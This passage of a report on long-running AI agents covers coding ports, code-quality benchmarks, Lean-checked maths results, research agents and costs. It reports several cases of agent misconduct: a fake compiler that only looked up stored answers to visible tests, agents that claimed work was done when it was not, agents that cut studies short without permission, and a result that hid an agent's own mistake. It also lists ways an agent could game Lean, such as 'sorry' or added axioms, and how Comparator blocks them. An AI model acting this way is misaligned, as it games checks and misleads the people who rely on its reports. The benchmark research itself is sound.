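All four accounts come from companies that sell coding agents, which have little reason to publish failed runs. The accounts show what is possible with a well-prepared project, but not how often such projects succeed. Only the Bun port had a finished program to work from and ended up in a product.

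### When more agents save time

One agent writing 80 tokens a second, the speed assumed earlier, would have needed 100 days to write the 690 million tokens that the Bun port took, even if it had never waited for a test. Many agents could share the work because an agent translating one file needed the original file and the two guides, but seldom needed to know what the others were doing. Bun's design already existed, so nobody had to decide how the parts should fit together.

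Agents building something new have to make those decisions, and every later task depends on them. Lin first asked a single agent to plan and build the browser, but it lost track of the work and repeatedly declared success too early. Later, several agents produced a simple browser, but its design was unsuitable for a full one. Lin blames the initial instructions. Adding more agents would have produced code faster without fixing the design.

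Agents that edit the same code also get in each other's way. Two minutes into the full translation of Bun, one agent set aside all the uncommitted changes in the shared folder, another restored them and a third discarded them. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies of the code. At Cursor, agents first coordinated through a shared file that only one could change at a time. Twenty agents got only as much done as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks and chose small, safe changes.

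Cursor's final system separates planning from programming. A main planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to other planners. Each worker receives one task, completes it on its own copy of the code and sends back a report, without contacting other workers. The planners can therefore keep track of the whole project while hundreds of workers each handle a small part.

The agents' finished work still has to be merged. Cursor originally had one agent check and merge all of it, but that agent became a bottleneck. At the system's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, a single merging agent would have had about 3.6 seconds for each. Requiring every commit to be free of errors didn't work either, because one typo could stop all the agents, and many would then try to fix it at once. Lin's team removed the merging agent and accepted a small, steady number of errors. Lin suggests having an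 agent clean up a copy of the code before each release.

OpenAI's run used the opposite rule, requiring the agent to fix every failed check before starting the next milestone. This prevents later work from building on a fault and delays only the one agent, but in a run with several hundred agents it can leave most of them with nothing useful to do.

Compiling and testing code can also take longer than writing it. When hundreds of Cursor's agents compiled the browser at once, the computer's disk couldn't keep up. A later run split the program into many self-contained packages, spent far less time compiling and did several times as much work. Sumner's 64 agents shared one machine, and a single search command could freeze its disk for minutes. At 80 tokens a second, the agents could have written seven times as much in eleven days as they did, so faster text generation alone would probably not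 have saved much time.

Smaller projects may not need several agents. A single agent rebuilt gotree in 14 hours, and dividing the work might have saved only a few hours.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass its tests and still be hard to read or change. In 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR judged none of the changes it reviewed ready to merge. Typical problems were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality. That model is now far out of date, but in a follow-up published in March 2026, project maintainers reviewed work by newer agents and would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests.

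Newer benchmarks include this kind of judgement in the score. FrontierCode gives no points to a change with a defect that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%. On Senior SWE-bench, which requires solutions to be both correct and tasteful, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first at 39.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *agentic Coding LEADERBOARDS*. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but even the best agents often produce work that an experienced reviewer would reject.

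### Code that agents extend repeatedly

Most coding benchmarks never require an agent to build on its own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does, in 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. The agent writes a small program, then extends it at each later stage without knowing what will come next. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. The agent then has to make the tool support two more languages, search for patterns in the code's structure, correct what it finds and finally support another three languages. An agent that built Python into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of it.

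The agent sees a description and examples, but never the tests. It starts each stage with a new conversation, so it knows its earlier work only from the code. The researchers also measured two aspects of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. Each function has a mass of

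mass = c × √n

where c is the number of independent paths through the function and n is its number of lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with c above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one large function with 20 paths, 100 lines and a mass of 200, and ten small functions, each with 4 paths, 25 lines and a mass of 20. The program's erosion is 0.5. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, so that it grows to 30 paths and 144 lines, the function's mass rises to 360 and the program's erosion rises to 0.64.

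None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all tests, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages. This measure is strict because an uncorrected mistake at one stage makes every later stage fail too. When only the new stage's tests are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function written by Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent repeated nearly identical code for seven options instead of writing it once. The researchers also measured 473 open-source Python projects:

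| | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The last two rows are less reliable than the first two. A step is a new stage for an agent, but for a project it is the interval between two sampled commits, which may contain much less new work. The results also don't show that messy code caused the failures, because later stages may have been harder.

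These runs were also short. GPT-5.5 averaged six minutes per stage, or about half an hour per problem, so the damage came from repeated extension rather than days of continuous work. A project lasting several days could involve many more extensions, but it would also leave time for cleanup, such as the separate workflows Sumner ran to remove duplicate code from Bun.

Instructions that listed bad habits to avoid improved the code at the start, and GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and in most cases quality still declined from stage to stage.

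More reasoning may also produce cleaner code. Snorkel AI's current leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, lists Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, its erosion was 0.50 instead of 0.70, but it cost four times as much per stage and passed slightly fewer stages (12.8% instead of 14.3%). Some older rows match the runs with special instructions, so differences between rows may not come from reasoning alone. The best result is still only 16.3%, by GPT-6 Astra.

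### When all the visible tests pass

Agents that can see the tests face a different problem. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programs to write, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests mostly check features one at a time, while the hidden ones combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The researchers measured the gap

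gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

and found that agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but often did much worse on the hidden ones. One database passed every visible test and only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature separately and they couldn't share information.

The gap tends to be larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, and found that this gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size explains only part of the variation, and some large programs had small gaps.

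More work did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. The agents improved their programs over many steps, usually for two to four hours in total, and in several settings the gap grew in the later steps. One agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, an agent produced a fake compiler that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the fake because its visible score was higher.

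Such cheating was rare. Most of the gap came from features that didn't work together or from missed special cases, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it "reward hacking", a term for raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap for some programs. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 on the C compiler task.

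They also tested Carlini's compiler, which had not been developed for their benchmark. They describe it as 186,000 lines long and written under continuous human supervision, whereas Carlini reports 100,000 lines and no active human intervention. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. On valid programs that combined several features, it passed more than 97%. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, because the tests used to develop it contained only valid ones. For example, it compiles programs that define the same variable twice or pass three numbers to a function that takes two.

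## Mathematics problems given up to three days

A test suite, such as the one Carlini used for his compiler, covers only the cases someone put into it. A mathematical proof has to hold in every case, and a program can check every step of one written in a formal language such as Lean. The check works the same way whether the search for the proof took a minute or three days.

Suppose an agent has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Lean lists what the agent may assume (a and b are odd) and what it still has to prove (a + b is even). The agent writes a as 2k + 1 and b as 2m + 1, then has to name a number whose double is a + b. Lean rejects k + m, because doubling it gives a number two less than a + b, but accepts k + m + 1, which completes the proof for all odd numbers.

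### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students, who work on six problems in two sessions of 4.5 hours each. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried that year's problems with two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which is specialized for geometry. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the systems solved four of the six problems. One took minutes, and others took up to three days.

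ZME Science's *DeepMind AI matches top students in solving Math Olympiad problems* reports that leading mathematicians gave the AI's solutions 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. But contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, so they would get no points for a proof that took three days, which is 48 times as long.

AlphaProof builds a proof step by step. A neural network suggests possible steps, Lean rejects the invalid ones and shows what remains to be proved after each valid one, and the search continues from the most promising positions. The search time depends heavily on the quality of the suggestions. With ten possible steps at every point, a proof of twenty steps is one of 10^20 sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years. If the network narrowed the choice to two steps at every point, there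 would be about a million sequences, and trying them all would take about one second.

The network learned to make these suggestions by trial and error, with Lean checking its attempts. It trained on 80 million mathematical statements that software had translated into Lean (Nature Asia, 2025). *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that AlphaProof also kept training while it attempted the hardest problems. It generated millions of variants of each problem and learned from trying to prove them. If the original problem is about all whole numbers, a variant might be about only even ones.

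The extra days were useful in large part because of that training. It changed AlphaProof during the attempt, so AlphaProof could be better at a problem on the third day than on the first. The commenter who doubted that even a thousand years would help GPT-4 was describing a model that stays the same while it runs.

### Gold-medal scores within the contest's time

A year later, Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score with an advanced version of Gemini, a general language model, in its Deep Think mode. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour sessions. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, whereas in 2024 experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The contest's graders marked the proofs and confirmed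 the score of 35 points.

OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, also within the contest's time limit. Three former medallists graded its proofs instead of the organisers, so the organisers did not confirm the score, though it may be correct.

In 2026, attention moved to open problems, which have no official graders or time limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* describes a solution that took the model about 80 minutes, plus 30 to write up. In October, OpenAI said an unreleased model had produced 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, and that almost all came from a single agent and a single prompt (reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

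A list of successes does not show how often a model fails. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in January 2026, a database that also recorded failed attempts at the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems showed success rates of only 1% to 2%, mostly on the easier problems.

### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests this more rigorously by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, some famous and some that hardly anyone has tried. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 still open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it.

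Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and has to prove or disprove it in Lean. The attempt ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time, whichever comes first. The model has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, run calculations, and check how much time and money it has left.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

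Problem 126 concerns the prime numbers that divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n different whole numbers. In the 1930s, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as a power of n, and its strongest proof gives the square root of n.

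Astra's failed attempts ran out of money long before the 72 hours were up. Its two solutions cost about $15 an hour, and at that rate the $300 budget would last about 20 hours. But Astra's prices were not yet public, so the researchers calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which are about half as high. The failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each, enough for roughly a day and a half at the same rate. With the extra money, Astra also solved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom leave that solution out of the score because it cost $405.

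### What further attempts added

The researchers then gave the same version of Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different agent setups, which raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Working time of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
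| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 hours |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | 8, 9, 16 and 17 hours |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

Every solution took at least five hours, so Astra would have scored zero in a session as long as the Olympiad's, assuming it worked at the same pace. Half of the successes on problems 74 and 126 came within ten hours, but none of the others did. The shortest success on problem 74 took about a quarter as long as the longest, so a single attempt is only a rough guide to how much time a problem needs.

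Astra made two to five full attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and solved none of them. Like METR's GPT-5 agent, it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on many more. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from longer attempts, because the number of attempts and the setup also changed.

Others have since solved more of the conjectures, bringing the total to 17 of 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Those solutions weren't produced under the benchmark's limits, so they can't be compared with Astra's 3%.

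### What Lean can and cannot settle

An agent with 72 hours has plenty of time to look for a way around the checker. It could redefine "odd" so that the statement becomes trivial, prove a similar but easier theorem, or declare the conjecture an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, called "sorry", that lets an unfinished proof compile.

Epoch AI therefore uses Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It takes only the text of the proof from the agent's environment, so tampering with the copy of Lean there doesn't affect the check. Comparator then compares the theorem and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, allows no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and has Lean's core checker recheck the whole proof.

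Comparator cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem Erdős intended. Contributors to an open library maintained by Google DeepMind had already written 50 of the 68 statements in Lean, and AI translated the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cautions that errors may remain.

Writing a proof in Lean can also be much more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, the ordinary proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library and had to be proved from scratch. Some of the 66 attempts counted as failures for Astra may have contained a correct idea that it could not formalise with the money available. The 80-minute solution from April did not have to be written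 in Lean, so its time is not directly comparable with Astra's 15 hours.

Checking a formal proof can be quick even when the proof is enormous. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's developers and the organisation behind its mathematical library certified it within a day, using several independent checkers. Understanding the proof will take much longer. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

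### When three days is fast

Three days is far too long for a contest but very short for a problem that has been open for decades. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, since every total from 0 to 15 arises in exactly one way. When the set consists of powers of two, the largest number is half of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was only about 22% of 2^n. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that this percentage could not get arbitrarily close to zero.

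For a problem that had been open for 95 years, it hardly matters whether the answer takes 27 hours or 84, although the 84-hour attempt would have exceeded the benchmark's time limit. But the ratio between 27 hours and 95 years doesn't measure how much faster Astra is than a mathematician. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao has pointed out that an Erdős problem that stayed open for 50 years may never have been seriously tried. People did try problem 1 and published improved bounds on it, but nobody recorded how many hours they spent.

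### Did the slow result predict the fast one?

In 2024, AlphaProof's result gave forecasters good reason to expect faster systems. It showed that a machine could find correct proofs for at least some Olympiad problems, so the remaining obstacle on those problems was time. But a single measurement of 72 hours could not show whether the sixteenfold reduction to 4.5 hours would take one year or ten.

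The fast result also came from a different kind of system. Gemini was a general model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, not a faster version of AlphaProof, and it would probably have reached gold even if nobody had built AlphaProof. Language models were improving rapidly at mathematics anyway. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant for top human experts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. That general improvement could by itself explain the gold medal.

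One such sequence is weak evidence for a rule, especially since a result that was still slow a year later would have attracted little attention. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, because Lean can give a model reliable feedback on millions of attempts. Success on Erdős problems may not carry over even to other fields of mathematics, a question that Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) discusses.

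A fairer test would list every task that AI can do only slowly in a given year, including those that look unpromising, and give the next year's systems a short time limit on the same tasks. Astra's five solved conjectures could start such a list, but a 2027 model that solves problem 1 in ten minutes may have been trained on the published solution. Epoch AI can keep comparisons between models fair by leaving out conjectures solved before a model's training data ends, but this removes the problems for which a slow result exists. By late October 2026, every model that Epoch AI had tested had training data from before the first solution, as far as the companies have published the dates. The test therefore works only for new models whose training data also ends before that solution.

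## Research and office work that no test can settle

Lean can check a proof, but no program can settle whether a scientific paper or a newsletter graphic is good, or which experiment to run next. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in many workplaces it isn't clear which task needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. An agent can still spend days on such work, but it has to judge for itself whether it is producing anything useful.

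### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported success rates for research tasks that its staff had given to agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The company estimated both the human hours and the success rates, so these figures are less firm than scores on a benchmark with fixed tasks and hidden tests. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

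That choice can matter a lot, because success depends heavily on the kind of work. The rates below come from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
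| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Suppose a team gives its agents 25 monitoring tasks for every 75 tasks of writing code that runs models. At these rates, the agents succeed on 38.5% of the total. If the team later reverses the proportions, the same agents succeed on 65.5%, a rise of 27 points, which is larger than either of OpenAI's. Such a large shift in the mix of tasks seems unlikely in seven months, and OpenAI released better models in that time. The agents therefore probably did improve, but the possibility of a smaller shift makes it hard to say by how much.

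Coding comes last in the table, which is surprising given how well agents do on programming benchmarks. This may be partly because code that serves a model to thousands of users tends to break visibly, while a wrong answer to a technical question may pass for a success. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. It also gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

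Meanwhile, researchers used far more agent time. The table shows what their daily use would have cost at list prices. The August figures come from an earlier OpenAI report.

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Agent time per researcher rose elevenfold from May to October, but much of the increase probably came from running several agents at once. Running sixteen agents on sixteen tasks doesn't give any agent longer to work, so the increase does not establish that more agent time caused the higher success rates.

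Agents also often had help with the tasks they completed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says that, in OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who steps in can tell the agent that it is on the wrong track, which it may not otherwise find out on this kind of work.

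OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. Asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30%. In a separate question about giving up staff, the median was 40%. But they credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said that his main idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change, Infobae reports.

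### Long runs with poor results

OpenAI's rates refer to human time, not to how long the agents worked. Two studies from autumn 2026 recorded agents' working time, and in both, long runs tended to have poor results.

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One of the 15 proposals asks how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its result fails. An AI agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions that the new paper has to meet. It then runs the new experiments on a computer and writes the paper. It has no time limit, and the researchers restart it up to five times if it stops before finishing.

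Nine agents wrote 135 papers, averaging 14 hours on each, and no paper met every condition. Poor record-keeping was part of the reason, since 128 papers lacked adequate files, such as a plan written before the results. But 83 also missed the scientific targets, and 114 failed a check for honesty. In 68 cases, the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had a median run of 19.5 hours and met 52% of the conditions for completeness and scientific success. GLM-5.3 worked for 13.9 hours and met 44%, the lowest share of all. GPT-5.6 Sol took only 2.9 hours and met 75%. (GPT-6 Astra came first with 84%, but it also graded all the papers, including its own.)

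Lee and colleagues then compared pairs of agents on the same problem. The longer run scored higher in only about a third of pairs. The share of pairs in which it scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower was −0.32. When they compared each agent's runs on different problems, the same difference was −0.06, too close to zero to show any relationship between run length and score.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) takes 16 image analysis tasks from published biological studies. In one, the agent must follow bacteria through 800 microscope images. It gets the raw images and a biologist's instructions but not the published result, which the researchers use to score its output from 0 to 1. Six agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, tried each task three times with up to four hours per run.

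The best agents scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on some routine tasks, such as outlining cells in flat images, but none scored above 0.05 on a task that involved measuring tiny spots in three dimensions. Runs that scored below 0.1 took about twice as long as successful ones. The agents rarely reported failure. In 32 of the 36 runs that delivered results, scored below 0.1 and ended with a message from the model itself, the model claimed that the task was complete.

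### Why poor runs take longer

These results don't show that extra time is useless, because hard tasks lead to both long runs and low scores. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 in a 10-minute run and 0.9 in a 20-minute run on an easy task, and 0.1 in a one-hour run and 0.2 in a two-hour run on a hard task. More time helps on both tasks, but anyone who looked only at run times and scores would think it did harm, because the two longest runs have the lowest scores.

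This can explain why Lee and colleagues found no relationship within each agent's own runs. Each agent wrote one paper per problem, so its longer and shorter runs were always on different problems. If harder problems took longer, their difficulty could have masked any benefit from the extra time.

Comparing different agents on the same problem avoids this difficulty but introduces another. A weak agent makes more mistakes and may spend hours repairing them. It may also run on a slower service, which adds hours but no work. So DeepSeek V4 Pro's 19.5 hours don't mean it would have written a better paper in three hours.

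*BIABench* allows a cleaner comparison, between runs by the same agent on the same task. In 70 cases, an agent's three attempts at a task had different scores, and the longest attempt was the best in 20 of them. Picking at random would have found the best about 23 times. Within a task, then, run time had almost no relation to the quality of the result. A biologist whose agent has worked unusually long on a new kind of image can suspect that the task is hard, but she can't use run time to choose between three results.

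Even these 70 cases don't measure what extra time does, because the agents decided when to stop. If an agent's first method misses half the cells, it has to find the fault and start again. It then takes longer than an agent whose method worked at once and may still end up with a worse result, even though it might have submitted nothing without the extra hour.

Neither of these studies measured the effect of time, because neither varied the time limit while keeping the agent and the tasks the same. Cole and colleagues did this in OWE-Bench. In *BIABench*, the four-hour limit stopped at most 4% of any agent's runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a longer limit would probably have changed little unless it had led the agents to plan differently. The limit cut off 21% of runs on Kimi K2.6, a weaker model that mostly had two hours, and some of those runs might have improved with more time.

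### What the agents did with their time

A longer time limit can't help much if an agent stops early or works on the wrong things. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out why the papers fell short. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or carried on instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it cut back the study without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

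One such check went wrong because it relied on an incomplete list. Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that started the experiments included them at only one. Fable then checked for completion using that program's list and found 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four of the planned ones had never started. Its later reviews relied on the same check, so they could not reveal the gap.

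GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that its new method beat the old one with 80% of the data but did worse with all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it had also missed other targets. It then wrote the paper anyway and checked that its records were complete.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which an agent finished seven hours early, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors wrote down these questions at the team's request, according to the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The same authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

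The two agents began with some ideas that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach over the next five days. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could see how much was left and had instructions to use it.

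The agents also received fairly good criticism from AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of doing new experiments. A caveat that the data are too weak is useful to a reader, but it doesn't strengthen the data.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Neither point casts much doubt on the records of the unspent money and the goals that the agents abandoned on the first day.

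### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested whether agents could do its own staff's work. In its latest trial, in November 2026, none of six models met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

Epoch AI applied this standard in an October round with earlier models, using 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task has a list of what a manager would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

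Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra had evidence of its mistake but presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. With another day, it might have rerun the experiment with a higher limit, but only if it had first identified the limit as a possible problem. Otherwise, it could have spent the day writing more about a false result.

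In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but produced a chart with too much information. A programming agent can learn from a failed test that its code is wrong, but Fable 5.1's environment had no similar check for a cluttered chart. The models generally did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment.

Epoch had already removed a simpler chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, its average scores will understate how much of Epoch's work agents can take over.

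### When more revision makes the work worse

A simple calculation shows how an agent's judgment limits the time that it can use well. Suppose a share p of its revisions would improve the work by one point and the rest would make it worse by one point. The agent judges each revision correctly with probability a, keeps those that it thinks are better and discards the others. Its average gain per revision is

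gain = p × a − (1 − p) × (1 − a) = a + p − 1

The first term counts the good revisions that it keeps, and the second the bad ones that it keeps by mistake.

Improvements are easy to find early on, but later most of the obvious ones are gone. If keeping a good revision adds one point and keeping a bad one subtracts one, an agent that judges 60% of revisions correctly gains an average of 0.3 points per revision when 70% of them are good. When only 30% are good, the same agent loses an average of 0.1 points per revision, so it does more harm the longer it works. An agent that judges 90% correctly still gains an average of 0.2 points at that stage and can usefully continue until only 10% of revisions are good.

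Real revisions differ in size, and an agent doesn't know what share of its ideas are good. Still, the calculation gives one reason why extra hours can stop helping sooner on a research paper than on a program with a good test suite. Even when test cases are provided, they can be unreliable, as they were in OWE-Bench.

A good judge is even harder to find for work like that in *BIABench*. Attempts by the same agent at the same task differed by more than 0.2 points in 40% of cases, so choosing the best of three could help a lot. But a biologist with new images has no published result to compare the attempts with. She could ask a second model whether each analysis used suitable methods and included quality checks. When Pan and colleagues tried this, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with the accuracy of the results, and 0.09 after they excluded runs that had failed almost completely.

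An expert cell biologist who reviewed 20 runs in the same way, without seeing the model's verdicts, did no better. The correlation between the biologist's ratings and the accuracy of the results was −0.03.

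## Speed, cost and human checking across the cases

The biologist's reviews took working time whether or not they caught an error. A company that uses agents has to include such hours, and the money it spends on failed runs, in the cost of each result. Most published cost figures include neither.

The table compares the main cases. A dagger (†) marks a figure calculated from other figures, and "est." marks an estimate. A machine hour is one hour of wall-clock time, however many agents are running.

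| Case | Wall-clock time | Human time | Model cost | Cost per machine hour | Verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone agent, GPT‑Live‑1 | about a second per reply | 0.2 seconds | 5 cents a minute, plus the larger model | $3†, plus the larger model | the caller | first on a customer service test |
| Writing a training task, Kimi K3 | 139 minutes on average | not given | $7.60† | $3.30† | automatic checker and a model as judge | usable in about 60% of sessions |
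| OWE-Bench task, Claude Fable 5.2 | about 8.5 hours† | not given | $105 | $12† | provided cases, then hidden ones | average score 54.6% |
| Rebuilding gotree, Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 hours | 80 to 680 hours (est.) | $251 | $18† | visible and hidden tests | 2,000 of 2,001 tests passed |
| Longest MirrorCode run | 19 days | not given | $2,600 | $5.70† | visible and hidden tests | not given |
| Porting Bun, up to 64 agents | 11 days | 6,000 hours (est.) | $165,000 | $625† | Bun's own tests | all tests passed, 19 faults found later |
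| Olympiad problems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | up to 3 days | 1.5 hours per problem | not given | unknown | Lean (AlphaProof only), then mathematicians | 4 of 6 solved between them, 3 by AlphaProof |
| Erdős problem 74, GPT-6 Astra | 15 hours | not given | $218 | $15† | Lean | conjecture disproved |
| Follow-up research papers, nine agents | 14 hours on average | not given | not given | unknown | list of conditions, graded by a model | none of 135 met every condition |

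In the cases with a single agent and a known cost, an hour of work cost about $3 to $18, far less than an hour of an engineer's time. The Bun port cost $625 an hour, but that paid for up to 64 agents, so each agent cost at least about $10 an hour.

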